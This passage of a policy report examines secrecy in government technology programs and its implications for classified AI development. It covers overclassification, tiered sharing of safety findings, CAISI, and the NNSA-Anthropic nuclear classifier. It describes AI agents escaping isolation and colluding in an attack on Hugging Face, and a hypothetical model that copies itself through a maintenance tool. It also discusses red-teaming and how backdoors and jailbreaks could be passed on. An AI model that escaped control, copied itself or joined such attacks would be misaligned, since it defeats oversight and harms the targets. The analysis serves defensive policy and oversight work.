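Timber Wind, by contrast, should not have been a special access program at all. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon's missile defense agency, began it in 1987 to develop a rocket that used a nuclear reactor to heat its propellant. The Federation of American Scientists exposed the program in 1991 and complained about its secrecy. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in December 1992 that the agency had not adequately justified the special access controls.

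By then the program had spent several years shielded from people who might have questioned whether a reactor should fly over populated areas. The government ended the work in 1994, after spending roughly $200 million. The A-12 and most other cases leave open whether a less restricted program could have protected the same technology. For the Timber Wind rocket, however, the inspector general had full access, reviewed the reasons for the extra secrecy, and found them too weak.

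### David Rush's invented program

David Rush, a senior CIA officer, used special access to steal. On October 6, 2026, he pleaded guilty in a federal court in Virginia to one count of wire fraud. He faces up to 20 years in prison at a sentencing scheduled for January 28, 2027, according to KJZZ's *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report.

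The Justice Department's *Former Federal Employee Pleads Guilty to Defrauding the Federal Government* (2026) says Rush created fictitious government authorities, including "a fabricated Special Access Program". According to the court filing KJZZ describes, he made up a "highly classified" program to justify buying property in Florida and a "sensitive government activity" to get gold bars. He had someone transfer about $145 million to a holding company formed at his direction, which bought four luxury properties. He also spent more than $1.8 million of public money on private flights. TechRadar's *CIA officer said he was developing hacking tools* gives the total as $193,590,400, including 298 gold bars worth about $46 million.

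Rush had real authority to direct government money, and he falsely claimed that high-ranking officials had approved his program. The people who carried out his instructions therefore saw a familiar kind of request from the right sort of person. His program had no visible results and a very short access list, but in these respects it differed from other special access programs only in degree.

Other details come from press reports published before the plea and based largely on unnamed sources. They remain allegations unless the court record confirms them. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official accused of stealing $40 million in gold* (2026) cites a Washington Post account that Rush "read in" two colleagues, formally admitting them to the supposed secret, which kept them from discussing it with anyone else. They may not have known the program was fake, and Rush reportedly persuaded one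 of them to send it millions of dollars through a fraudulent contract. The Washington Times (2026) cites reports that he described the program as a plan to keep the government running after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, and that the CIA put several senior officials on leave after linking them to his requests.

The CIA caught the officer itself, which counts in favor of its internal controls. Știrile ProTV's *Fost agent CIA, acuzat că a deturnat 194 de milioane de dolari*, a Romanian news report, says prosecutors date the scheme from October 2025 to his arrest in May 2026. NPR's *Former senior CIA officer took home gold bars and millions in cash* says he apparently came under scrutiny after he began asking for gold and foreign currency in November, requests that continued until March. Investigators then searched a storage space he used at the agency and found only part of the cash.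 When the FBI filed its affidavit, the CIA had found no record of why he said he needed the money.

His other lies lasted much longer. The affidavit accuses him of claiming two degrees he did not have in order to join the CIA in 2009, and of inventing a career as a Navy pilot. He also claimed military leave for ten years after leaving the Navy Reserve. He held a top-level clearance throughout. A registrar's office could have exposed the degree claims without access to classified information.

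In June, when prosecutors had charged Rush only over the false leave, his lawyer said he had obtained the gold properly for work and kept it locked in his basement. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-CIA Officer to Remain in Jail After Partially Sealed Hearing* (2026) reports that she described his job as "bizarre and secretive at times". The judge had seen evidence that the public had not, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the gold might be part of an unusual but genuine operation. The guilty plea has largely resolved that question. KJZZ reports that Rush also admitted under questioning that he had given a foreign official information about the identity of a secret American source, but prosecutors have not charged him over this.

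An outsider had already tried a similar fraud on a smaller scale. Garrison Courtney, a former spokesman for the Drug Enforcement Administration, pleaded guilty in 2020 to posing as a covert CIA officer in a secret program. He took more than $4.4 million from at least a dozen companies, according to the Justice Department's *Former DEA Official Pleads Guilty to Elaborate $4 Million Fraud Scheme*. Federal News Network's *Ex–federal worker pretended to be CIA to steal millions* reports that he also deceived a federal contracting office and used it to pay one of his victims. When people asked why they had not been paid, he accused them of leaking, and he accused one person who doubted him of being an Iranian spy.

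Courtney had no real authority, yet he used the duty of silence against people who asked sensible questions. Because only a handful of officials may create a real special access program, a confidential register that any cleared employee could consult before moving money would be an inexpensive defense against both frauds. It would not stop an official with the power to create a program from doing so for a bad reason, which the Timber Wind finding suggests can happen.

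### Secret programs that worked

Several secret programs did better than most open ones. President Eisenhower approved one of them, the U-2 spy plane, in November 1954. It flew the following August and was photographing the Soviet Union by July 1956. Lockheed delivered the aircraft under budget. The CIA and Lockheed kept the team small and let engineers make decisions quickly, which was easier with fewer reviewers.

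CORONA, the first American photographic spy satellite, is a better argument for patience than for speed. A dozen attempts failed before the United States recovered a capsule from orbit in August 1960. The next mission brought back film, and the program ran until 1972. The government hid the satellites' purpose by launching them under a public cover name, Discoverer, but newspapers reported the failed launches, so some of the poor results were public. This weakens the argument its defenders can make that a public program might have lost its funding after so many failures.

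The F-117 stealth fighter is the closest comparison to the A-12 because both depended on avoiding radar and the Pentagon protected both with special access controls. Lockheed received the development contract in November 1978, flew the aircraft in June 1981 and had it ready for combat in 1983, though the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988. Lockheed had first tested the shape on two small demonstrators, which both crashed but showed that it worked before the Air Force paid for a full-size aircraft. The A-12's contractors, by contrast, tried to develop new materials while meeting a production schedule.

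In all three successes, the customer could also tell whether the system worked, by checking whether the photographs were sharp or whether radar detected the aircraft. Senior officials with the power to cancel the U-2 and CORONA followed both programs closely and saw the results. Good supervision by senior officials can make up for some of the missing review, at least when there are few such programs and their results are easy to judge.

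Open programs fail as well. McDonnell Douglas was building the C-17 transport for the Air Force while it worked on the A-12. Both programs had fixed-price contracts, ran late and exceeded their price ceilings, but the C-17 was less secret. In 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin dismissed the general who had managed the C-17, after the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had improperly helped the company with its finances. The C-17 eventually became a successful aircraft, partly because the Pentagon kept paying for it while its defects were publicly known.

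### Why the failure rate is unknown

These cases do not show whether secret programs fail more often than open ones, because scandals are overrepresented among known secret programs. A cancelled contract leads to lawsuits, an arrest produces court filings, and people who think an agency has wasted billions talk to reporters. A secret program that meets its budget gives nobody a similar reason to disclose it, and some of the best may still be classified.

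The public record is also biased in the opposite direction, because agencies like to declassify their triumphs and can close disappointing programs quietly. The CIA, for example, has published admiring histories of the U-2 and CORONA. Rush drew attention by requesting tens of millions of dollars in gold, but an official who padded a genuine contract by 5 percent would be much harder to notice.

Correcting for either bias would require the total number of secret programs, along with each one's original budget and final cost. The Pentagon publishes cost reports on many large open programs, but the law requiring those reports excludes highly sensitive classified ones. Even complete figures would not isolate the effect of secrecy, because officials don't assign it at random. They may give special access protection to the most urgent or difficult work, or to programs with unusually good staff.

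The individual cases are more useful for identifying how failures happen than how often. Access rules in the A-12 program delayed a capable reviewer, whose estimate took one day. In the Rush case, the duty of silence reportedly kept colleagues from checking whether a program was real. Either problem could happen again, whatever the overall failure rate.

### Measuring cost and progress in a secret AI program

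A reviewer of the A-12 could ask whether the plane had flown and how much it weighed. AI projects have fewer such milestones. A model can finish training on time and still be disappointing, and its developers can describe the result in many ways, some of which would be much harder to check than others.

| Question | Evidence a cleared reviewer could use | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How much has the project spent on computing? | Invoices, chip counts, electricity use | A contractor may run secret and commercial work on the same machines and decide how to divide the bill |
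| What will it cost to finish? | Costs of earlier models | Methods change quickly, and managers can redefine what counts as finished |
| What can the model do? | Test results, direct trials | Managers may choose flattering tests, and no customers can contradict them |
| Is the model safe enough to use? | Incident logs, attempts to make it misbehave | A short list of incidents may mean a safe model or a weak search |
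| How far ahead of rivals is it? | Public models, intelligence on foreign laboratories | The estimates about rivals may be in another compartment, and no outside expert can challenge the comparison |

Computing costs are the easiest to audit, because an accountant can count chips without knowing what the model does, but the sums involved would still make fraud easier to hide. The full amount Rush stole would be a small item in a large data center's budget, and a reviewer cannot tell from an invoice whether a month of computing produced a useful experiment or a failed one.

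Forecasts would be less reliable for a classified AI program than for the A-12. Christle could work from the contractors' own cost and schedule records, which followed a standard government format, and from long experience with aircraft. The government has no comparable history of building frontier models, and most people who know what one should cost work for the companies that would bid for the contract. The access list would have to include employees of competing developers or leave out many of the qualified reviewers. Including them would expose one company's methods to another, and fear of that exposure kept the A-12's two contractors from cooperating.

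Claims about a project's safety and its lead over rivals would be the hardest to check. A safety claim depends partly on failures that nobody has found, so a reviewer needs to know how hard the testers looked as well as what they reported. The size of the lead depends on secret information about someone else's project. The case for secrecy and more funding would also rest on that figure. A manager could request funds by claiming that a rival was catching up or that the project was about to pull ahead, and few people would know enough to dispute either claim.

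## Overclassification and the sharing of safety knowledge

AI developers working under classification could miss out on safety knowledge, as the A-12's contractors said they had missed out on stealth know-how. The developers might then have to rediscover a flaw that another project had already found. How much knowledge they missed would depend partly on how carefully officials decided what to classify. Overclassification means classifying information unnecessarily, at too high a level, or for too long.

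### Why officials classify too much

Officials can lose their clearance or job, and sometimes go to prison, for disclosing a secret, but they risk almost nothing by marking a harmless document Secret. Executive Order 13526 lets agencies discipline people who knowingly, willfully or negligently classify information in violation of its rules, but agencies very rarely do so. In 2011 J. William Leonard, a former director of the Information Security Oversight Office, filed a complaint with the office about the classification of a congratulatory NSA email that prosecutors had used against Thomas Drake, one of the insiders who had criticized Trailblazer. The office found no violation.

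Overclassifying a document also harms people the classifying official never meets, such as an engineer in another agency who would have recognized the problem it describes.

Only a small number of officials may make the original decision to classify information. Other cleared employees classify "derivatively", which means they reuse classified material in a new document and carry over its markings. The National Archives reported 39,240 original decisions in fiscal year 2016 and 55,206,368 derivative ones, or about 1,400 for each original. One overcautious decision can therefore spread to many documents whose writers never considered whether it was right.

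Those authors are supposed to consult a classification guide, which lists what an agency protects, at what level and why. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) covers a review of nine guides from the Commerce Department, the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Eight were deficient. Three either gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but the office did not say which guides were deficient or whether any dealt with AI. At one agency with a sound guide, none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew it existed.

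Vague standards make overclassification worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* notes that the State Department often approves a document for release and the CIA then insists on keeping it secret. A 1947 law protects intelligence "sources and methods" without clearly defining them. *Testimony of Scott Amey about Burdens of Overclassification and Government Secrecy* argued that this wording had led agencies to conceal nearly every piece of information in the intelligence community. An AI laboratory inside an intelligence agency could easily describe an ordinary evaluation technique as a protected method.

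Some officials classify information to avoid embarrassment, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its human experiments. The current order bans this, but inspectors found in 2024 that one agency's training for derivative classifiers left out some required material on the order's prohibitions. Bad motives may not be the main cause of improper classification, though. The Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* quotes an official with 30 years in government who blamed it mostly on ignorance and added that the consequences were the same.

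### The scale of the problem

The fullest official study came from the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. Its twelve members included insiders such as a former director of central intelligence and a former head of the National Reconnaissance Office. The commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot know, and warned that too much of it leaves even policymakers badly informed. Its main recommendation was a law to govern classification. Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*, told Congress that most of what the commission recommended had never happened.

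The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that security rules encouraged overclassification and that agencies punished nobody for failing to share information. CIA officers had known since early 2000 that one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa, but the FBI did not start looking for him until late August 2001. Secrecy was only one of the causes, since officials had also misunderstood the legal limits on what intelligence officers could tell criminal investigators.

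Several officials have put a number on the problem:

- Rodney McDaniel, a senior National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought that only about 10 percent of classification protected real secrets.
- Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of classified information was overclassified.
- Thomas Kean, who chaired the September 11 commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read did not need to be classified.
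- A Defense Science Board task force suggested in 1970 that the Pentagon could cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent.

None of these estimates comes from a random sample checked by independent reviewers. They also use different definitions. A document marked Top Secret that should be Secret counts toward Haave's half but not toward Kean's three-quarters, and the task force was partly considering how long secrets last. Kean mostly read papers on terrorism, which may not resemble papers on submarine engines. The estimates are informed impressions, and their average would not be meaningful.

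The task force's reasoning is more relevant to AI than its percentage. It thought technical secrets rarely last five years, and that others often learn them in as little as one year. If that was right about the technology of 1970, an AI method that several laboratories are pursuing probably won't stay secret longer than that.

Official statistics do not settle the question either, because they measure the number of classification decisions, not whether those decisions were justified. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004* gives 351,150 original decisions and about 15.3 million derivative ones. By 2016, original decisions had fallen by 89 percent and derivative decisions had more than tripled, so the same reports could support a claim that secrecy was shrinking or that it was growing rapidly. Part of the growth in derivative decisions came from a change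 in 2009, when the office began asking agencies to count emails and other electronic documents. The 2016 figure for original decisions was the lowest ever reported, but the Federation of American Scientists (2017) warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. In 2017 the number rose by almost half.

Agencies always estimated their counts of derivative classification decisions by extrapolating from samples, and the Information Security Oversight Office acknowledged that it had trouble analyzing those estimates accurately. It has published no government-wide count since the one for 2017. Cost figures are also uncertain. The National Archives put the annual cost of the classification system at more than $18.39 billion in 2017. Reported spending on one component, security clearance investigations, later fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million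 in 2024. The Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether spending had really changed that much.

According to its latest report, inspectors examined 161 classified documents from five agencies in fiscal year 2024 and found errors in 34 percent. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Other documents named the wrong authority or set the wrong duration. These errors make it harder to check whether a classification is justified, but the 34 percent figure does not measure how often documents are overclassified, and the agencies were not a random sample of the government.

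Complaints from people who work with the system are better evidence that the problem is serious. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a panel discussion of how chronic overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. On October 5, 2026, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote in a memo that outdated procedures led to incorrect classifications and trapped vital data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice in August had cited high error rates and frequent overclassification. The memo and the notice both promote new software, so their writers had a reason to criticize the old process.

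Feinberg ordered that a limited version of that software, which uses AI to help with classification decisions, be ready within 180 days. It could make markings more consistent and might finally produce usable statistics. But if it learns from past markings, it will also reproduce the overcautious ones.

### Oak Ridge and Los Alamos

Need-to-know rules can create a danger even when officials have classified every document correctly. The best-known example comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked during the Second World War at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He described it in a lecture about thirty years later.

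The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising the proportion of the type that sustains a chain reaction. By Feynman's account, senior people there knew what they were producing but not how a bomb worked, and the workers under them did not know what they were making. The Army intended this. Emilio Segrè, Feynman's colleague from Los Alamos, visited Oak Ridge to sort out its measurements and saw men moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle enriched uranium the same way, and they said they would.

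The Army knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and that the Oak Ridge plant would not gather that much in one place. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium far more readily, so a much smaller quantity can start a chain reaction in water. The reaction would not explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill people nearby. Nobody had told the staff at Oak Ridge about this, so they were storing uranium without accounting for the risk.

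Segrè inspected the plant, and physicists at Los Alamos calculated how much material each area could safely hold. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, then sent Feynman to explain the results. He told Feynman to say, if anyone objected, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the people working there understood how it worked. Feynman argued that the workers could not follow rules they did not understand. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes, then let him explain neutrons to the engineers, who then redesigned parts of the plant.

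Feynman was a famous storyteller, and no such accident happened at Oak Ridge during the war, so it's hard to know how close the plant came to one. But the physics is sound, and the hazard was real. In June 1958 enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction, which exposed eight workers to dangerous radiation. By then the plant's engineers understood the risk. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, two Los Alamos physicists who understood these reactions as well as anyone, had also died after accidents in 1945 and 1946. Sharing knowledge gives people a chance to avoid accidents, but they can still be careless or unlucky.

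At the Manhattan Project, General Groves regarded compartmentation as the heart of security: each person should know everything needed for the job and nothing more. He also thought it kept scientists at their own work. Oppenheimer objected that people designing a single device had to be able to discuss all of it. Under their compromise, scientific staff at Los Alamos could talk freely among themselves and attend a regular colloquium on the laboratory's problems, but they lived behind a fence and needed permission to discuss the work with other sites.

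The laboratory gained from this arrangement. In 1944 James Tuck, a British physicist who had worked on armor-piercing explosives, suggested shaping the charges around a plutonium core so that they focused the blast inward. The plutonium bomb depended on that idea. But Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the same British mission, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. It's unclear how much of that leak would have been prevented by Groves' rule, because Fuchs was assigned to calculations on the same inward blast and needed to know a great deal about it.

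A secret AI project could repeat Oak Ridge's mistake. Suppose testers find that a model tries to copy itself whenever it gets access to a certain maintenance tool, and they file the result in their own compartment. The technicians who run the data center are in another compartment, and they install the tool to save time, without breaking any rule they know about. To prevent this, the testers would have to tell the technicians which tool to avoid, and probably why, so that the technicians could recognize the same risk in later tools with different names.

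### What other developers need, and what would help an attacker

Developers build frontier models by similar methods, so a fault in one may well exist in others. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave hostile or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers at OpenAI studied the effect and found that a little further training on harmless examples largely reversed it. Any company that customizes models could use both results. An attacker could also learn from them how to corrupt a model, but would need to be able to retrain it.

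Most safety findings have a part that other developers need and a part that would mainly help an attacker.

| Finding | What other developers need | What would help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A model escaped its test environment | Which kind of control failed, how staff noticed and how long they took | The exact method, while other systems still have the same hole |
| A test gives misleading scores | What it measures, how models game it, how often it is wrong | The questions, and the score that brings a government review |
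| Training produced a hidden fault | What caused it, how to detect it, what fixed it | A recipe for planting the fault, or the phrase that sets it off |
| A model's safeguards failed | The type of request that got through and the defenses that worked | Wording that still gets through |
| A model can help someone build a weapon | How capable it is and how sure the testers are | The instructions it gave |

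The training row is the hardest to divide, because explaining what caused a fault often also shows how to reproduce it. The first row is easier to divide. For example, public reports on the Hugging Face breach let other developers look for similar weaknesses without giving everyone a ready-made attack. The halt to most of CAISI's public reports has cut off one source of findings on tests and safeguards.

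Government secrecy already applies to evaluation methods. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that classifying the cyber benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. But she points out that many security professionals at critical infrastructure companies will not know the results, and that developers without a clearance may not learn how their own model performed. These are the people who would have to fix the weaknesses. The government could protect the test by keeping its questions secret and still warn them when models become able to attack a certain kind of industrial controller.

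Warnings can also fail to reach the people who need them when nothing is classified. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that this could be disastrous at another plant. The company did not pass clear instructions to its customers, and in March 1979 the same sequence led to the accident at Three Mile Island. Somebody has to be responsible for getting a warning to the people who need it, and if the warning is classified, somebody also has to find out whether those people may receive it.

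### How many people are looking

Classification also reduces the number of people who might find a flaw. Suppose that each reviewer independently has a 5 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that all five members of a cleared team miss it is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, so the team finds it about 23 percent of the time. A group of sixty reviewers would find it about 95 percent of the time. In general, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers finds a flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance for each one.

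The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, and reviewers are never fully independent. They read the same papers, use the same tools and may ask the same AI model for help. If none of them would think to look for 40 percent of flaws, each would need an 8.3 percent chance of finding any other flaw to keep an overall chance of 5 percent. Five such reviewers would find a flaw about 21 percent of the time, almost as often as before. Sixty would find it only about 60 percent of the time, and adding more similar reviewers could not raise the chance above 60 percent. Openness to many people therefore helps most if they think differently, as Tuck did when he brought experience from another kind of weapon.

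Better access can make up for having fewer reviewers. If five cleared reviewers can examine a model's internals and each has a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw, at least one of them will find it 67 percent of the time, assuming their chances are independent. Matching that would take about 22 outsiders with a 5 percent chance each. Judging by the experiments of Goyal and colleagues, internal access might make that much difference for some tasks but not for others.

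The same formula also counts against openness. If each person who learns a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with five people and about 45 percent with sixty. Leaking a safety flaw that every developer needs to fix may do little harm, but leaking a working method of attack could do a lot. A government therefore has to decide for each kind of information whether the extra reviewers are worth the extra risk.

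### Sharing dangerous results in tiers

Some results are dangerous in themselves, as the physicists who withheld the graphite measurement understood. Mark and Scher compare advances in AI algorithms to nuclear science and consider classifying research a sound way to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors. They also note that scientists had published the basic physics of the bomb over the preceding decades. Their argument is strongest for research that makes a model more capable. Safety research sometimes has the same effect, because a technique that draws out a model's hidden abilities during a test also works for someone who wants to use them.

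Tiered sharing would give different readers different parts of a finding instead of classifying all of it. The public would learn what kind of model had failed, in what general way, and how serious the failure was. Developers with similar systems would get enough technical detail to test for the fault and repair it. Only cleared reviewers and the people making the repair would see a working attack. Intelligence agencies already do something similar with "tearline" reports, in which the text below a marked line carries a lower classification so that more people can read it.

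Software companies control when security information is released as well as who receives it. A researcher who finds a security hole usually tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed it. This works less well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall or repair copies that others have downloaded. Some channels exist for the middle tier. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and Hickok notes that Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities. Neither guarantees that a secret government project would share information about its own failures.

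A partial report can still be valuable. If 55 outsiders see only a redacted account and each has a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw, adding them to the five cleared reviewers raises the chance that someone finds it from 67 to 89 percent, assuming everyone works independently. With the same shared blind spot as before, the chance rises only from 52 to 59 percent. The benefit depends on the outsiders noticing things the cleared team would miss, and on the redacted account containing enough information for them to do so.

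The main difficulty is that officials would choose the tier, with the same incentives that lead them to overclassify now. The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes fining senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and paying staff who successfully challenge a classification. The rewards would be easier to introduce because each needs only a ruling on one document. Fining leaders fairly would require measuring how often their agency overclassifies, which nobody does reliably now.

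## Cleared safety institutes and outside evaluators

A few cleared reviewers with deep access to a model can do some of the work of a much larger group of outsiders. Several government bodies already test frontier models, some in secret, but none of the American ones can block a release. In August 2026, three private researchers published a detailed investigation of an AI incident. Their experience is the best available guide to what outsiders contribute when the work isn't classified.

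### What a cleared evaluator needs

A cleared evaluator needs a version of the model with reduced safeguards. A released model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain information on how to make them, and someone who stole it or got around its refusals could use that information. Under a White House memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, the Energy Department was to test models mostly unmodified and, where appropriate, with extra training that might improve their performance.

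The tests also need secure computers, because the government does not want to put its questions on the company's ordinary machines and the company does not want to put its model on the government's. NSM-25 called for "technical and legal tooling" to move models quickly into government facilities.

Evaluators also need classified knowledge of the threat. Someone who has never seen a real weapon design cannot easily tell whether one described by a model would work. Few people know both weapons and AI, and those who know AI best seldom hold clearances. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered agencies to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government. It also ordered a plan for secure computing facilities, including an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Both measures could help evaluators.

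Finally, evaluators need the right to report unwelcome findings to someone who can act on them and has no stake in the project. Existing bodies are weakest on this point.

### CAISI's money, directors and influence

CAISI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's models, but it has little money. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year government loan, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

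CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer says observers attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then became acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

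On November 8 the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer its specific questions about CAISI. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both could happen, but an acting director with no fixed term would have little protection after delivering a finding the White House disliked.

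No law requires the government or the companies to follow CAISI's advice. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before its parent, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls in June. But Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

With so little money, CAISI also relies on private partners. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, released 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The best answered roughly 67 percent correctly, and models often answered questions they had recognized as potentially dangerous. Scale published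 the results but withheld the test data, as the government could do with its classified tests. A weakness of this arrangement is that a firm that also works for private customers may want business from the developers whose models it measures.

A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A discussion draft of a larger bill would authorize $100 million. Transformer reports talk of moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense department. Energy and Defense have the classified facilities that CAISI lacks, but Defense would also be a customer for the models.

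### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has more than three times CAISI's staff and, according to Transformer, more influence. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because companies choose what to put in these documents and CAISI may have reported flaws privately.

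The institute has close links to British intelligence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, became its interim director. Its findings have still appeared in public documents, so the move toward the intelligence agencies in Washington need not prevent findings from being published there.

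American companies give the British institute access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its work with both bodies as voluntary, with access at various stages of a model's development. If the United States classified frontier development, British access could end immediately. In a similar case, Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 and did not restore it until 1958.

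### Nuclear tests with Anthropic

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts red-teamed the model by trying to make it reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot would continue with a newer model until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

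After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started work on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmful and harmless. Anthropic describes four steps:

- The NNSA listed signs that distinguish weapons work from talk of nuclear power, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
- Anthropic built the classifier from the list.
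- Anthropic generated artificial test conversations from the NNSA's examples, so that it did not have to hand over its users' conversations and the NNSA did not have to reveal secrets.
- The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were right. Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Together these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at just over 300, so the test probably included only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless prompts would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80.

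False alarms matter more in real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless. On some of Anthropic's live traffic, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

This is a working example of tiered sharing. The NNSA kept the weapons secrets, while Anthropic got a list it could use and planned to offer the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic's account reports how well the filter did on test prompts but includes no results from the year of red-teaming, so the public did not learn how much information the models could provide about building a nuclear weapon.

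### The 2024 division of work and its repeal

NSM-25 divided frontier model testing among agencies by type of risk. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was to be AI companies' main point of contact and to lead the unclassified tests, except those for nuclear risks.

| Risk | Testers under NSM-25 | Position since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | CAISI, unclassified; NSA, classified | Executive Order 14409 requires a classified process |
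| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department through the NNSA, classified and unclassified | NSPM-11 has no equivalent instruction |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI, unclassified; Energy, Homeland Security and CAISI to plan classified tests | NSPM-11 has no equivalent instruction |
| Models acting on their own | CAISI, unclassified | NSPM-11 has no equivalent instruction |

Agencies had to send CAISI their results within 30 days, subject to the secrecy rules, so one office would have seen a model's different risks together. CAISI and the Energy Department each had to report to the president every year on what they had found, whether it needed fixing, and whether the testing methods were good enough. The testing section of NSM-25 did not require them to report to Congress or the public.

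NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The new memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had until early October to submit standard testing methods to two White House officials, who review them before any publication.

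Those methods are for national security uses of AI, and a model can suit an intelligence agency's purposes and still be dangerous when released to the public. Agencies keep their ordinary legal authority, so the NNSA and CAISI may continue testing, but the deadlines and the duty to share results are gone. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex by early September. The annex may have restored some of these duties, but the public would have no way to know.

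### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, but the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report in late August. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published a separate report on August 26. Platformer pointed out that no rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail.

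The terms appear in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On July 29 the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the misbehavior. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the adequacy of the planned repairs and how training had produced the behavior. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should trace such causes and might take weeks or months.

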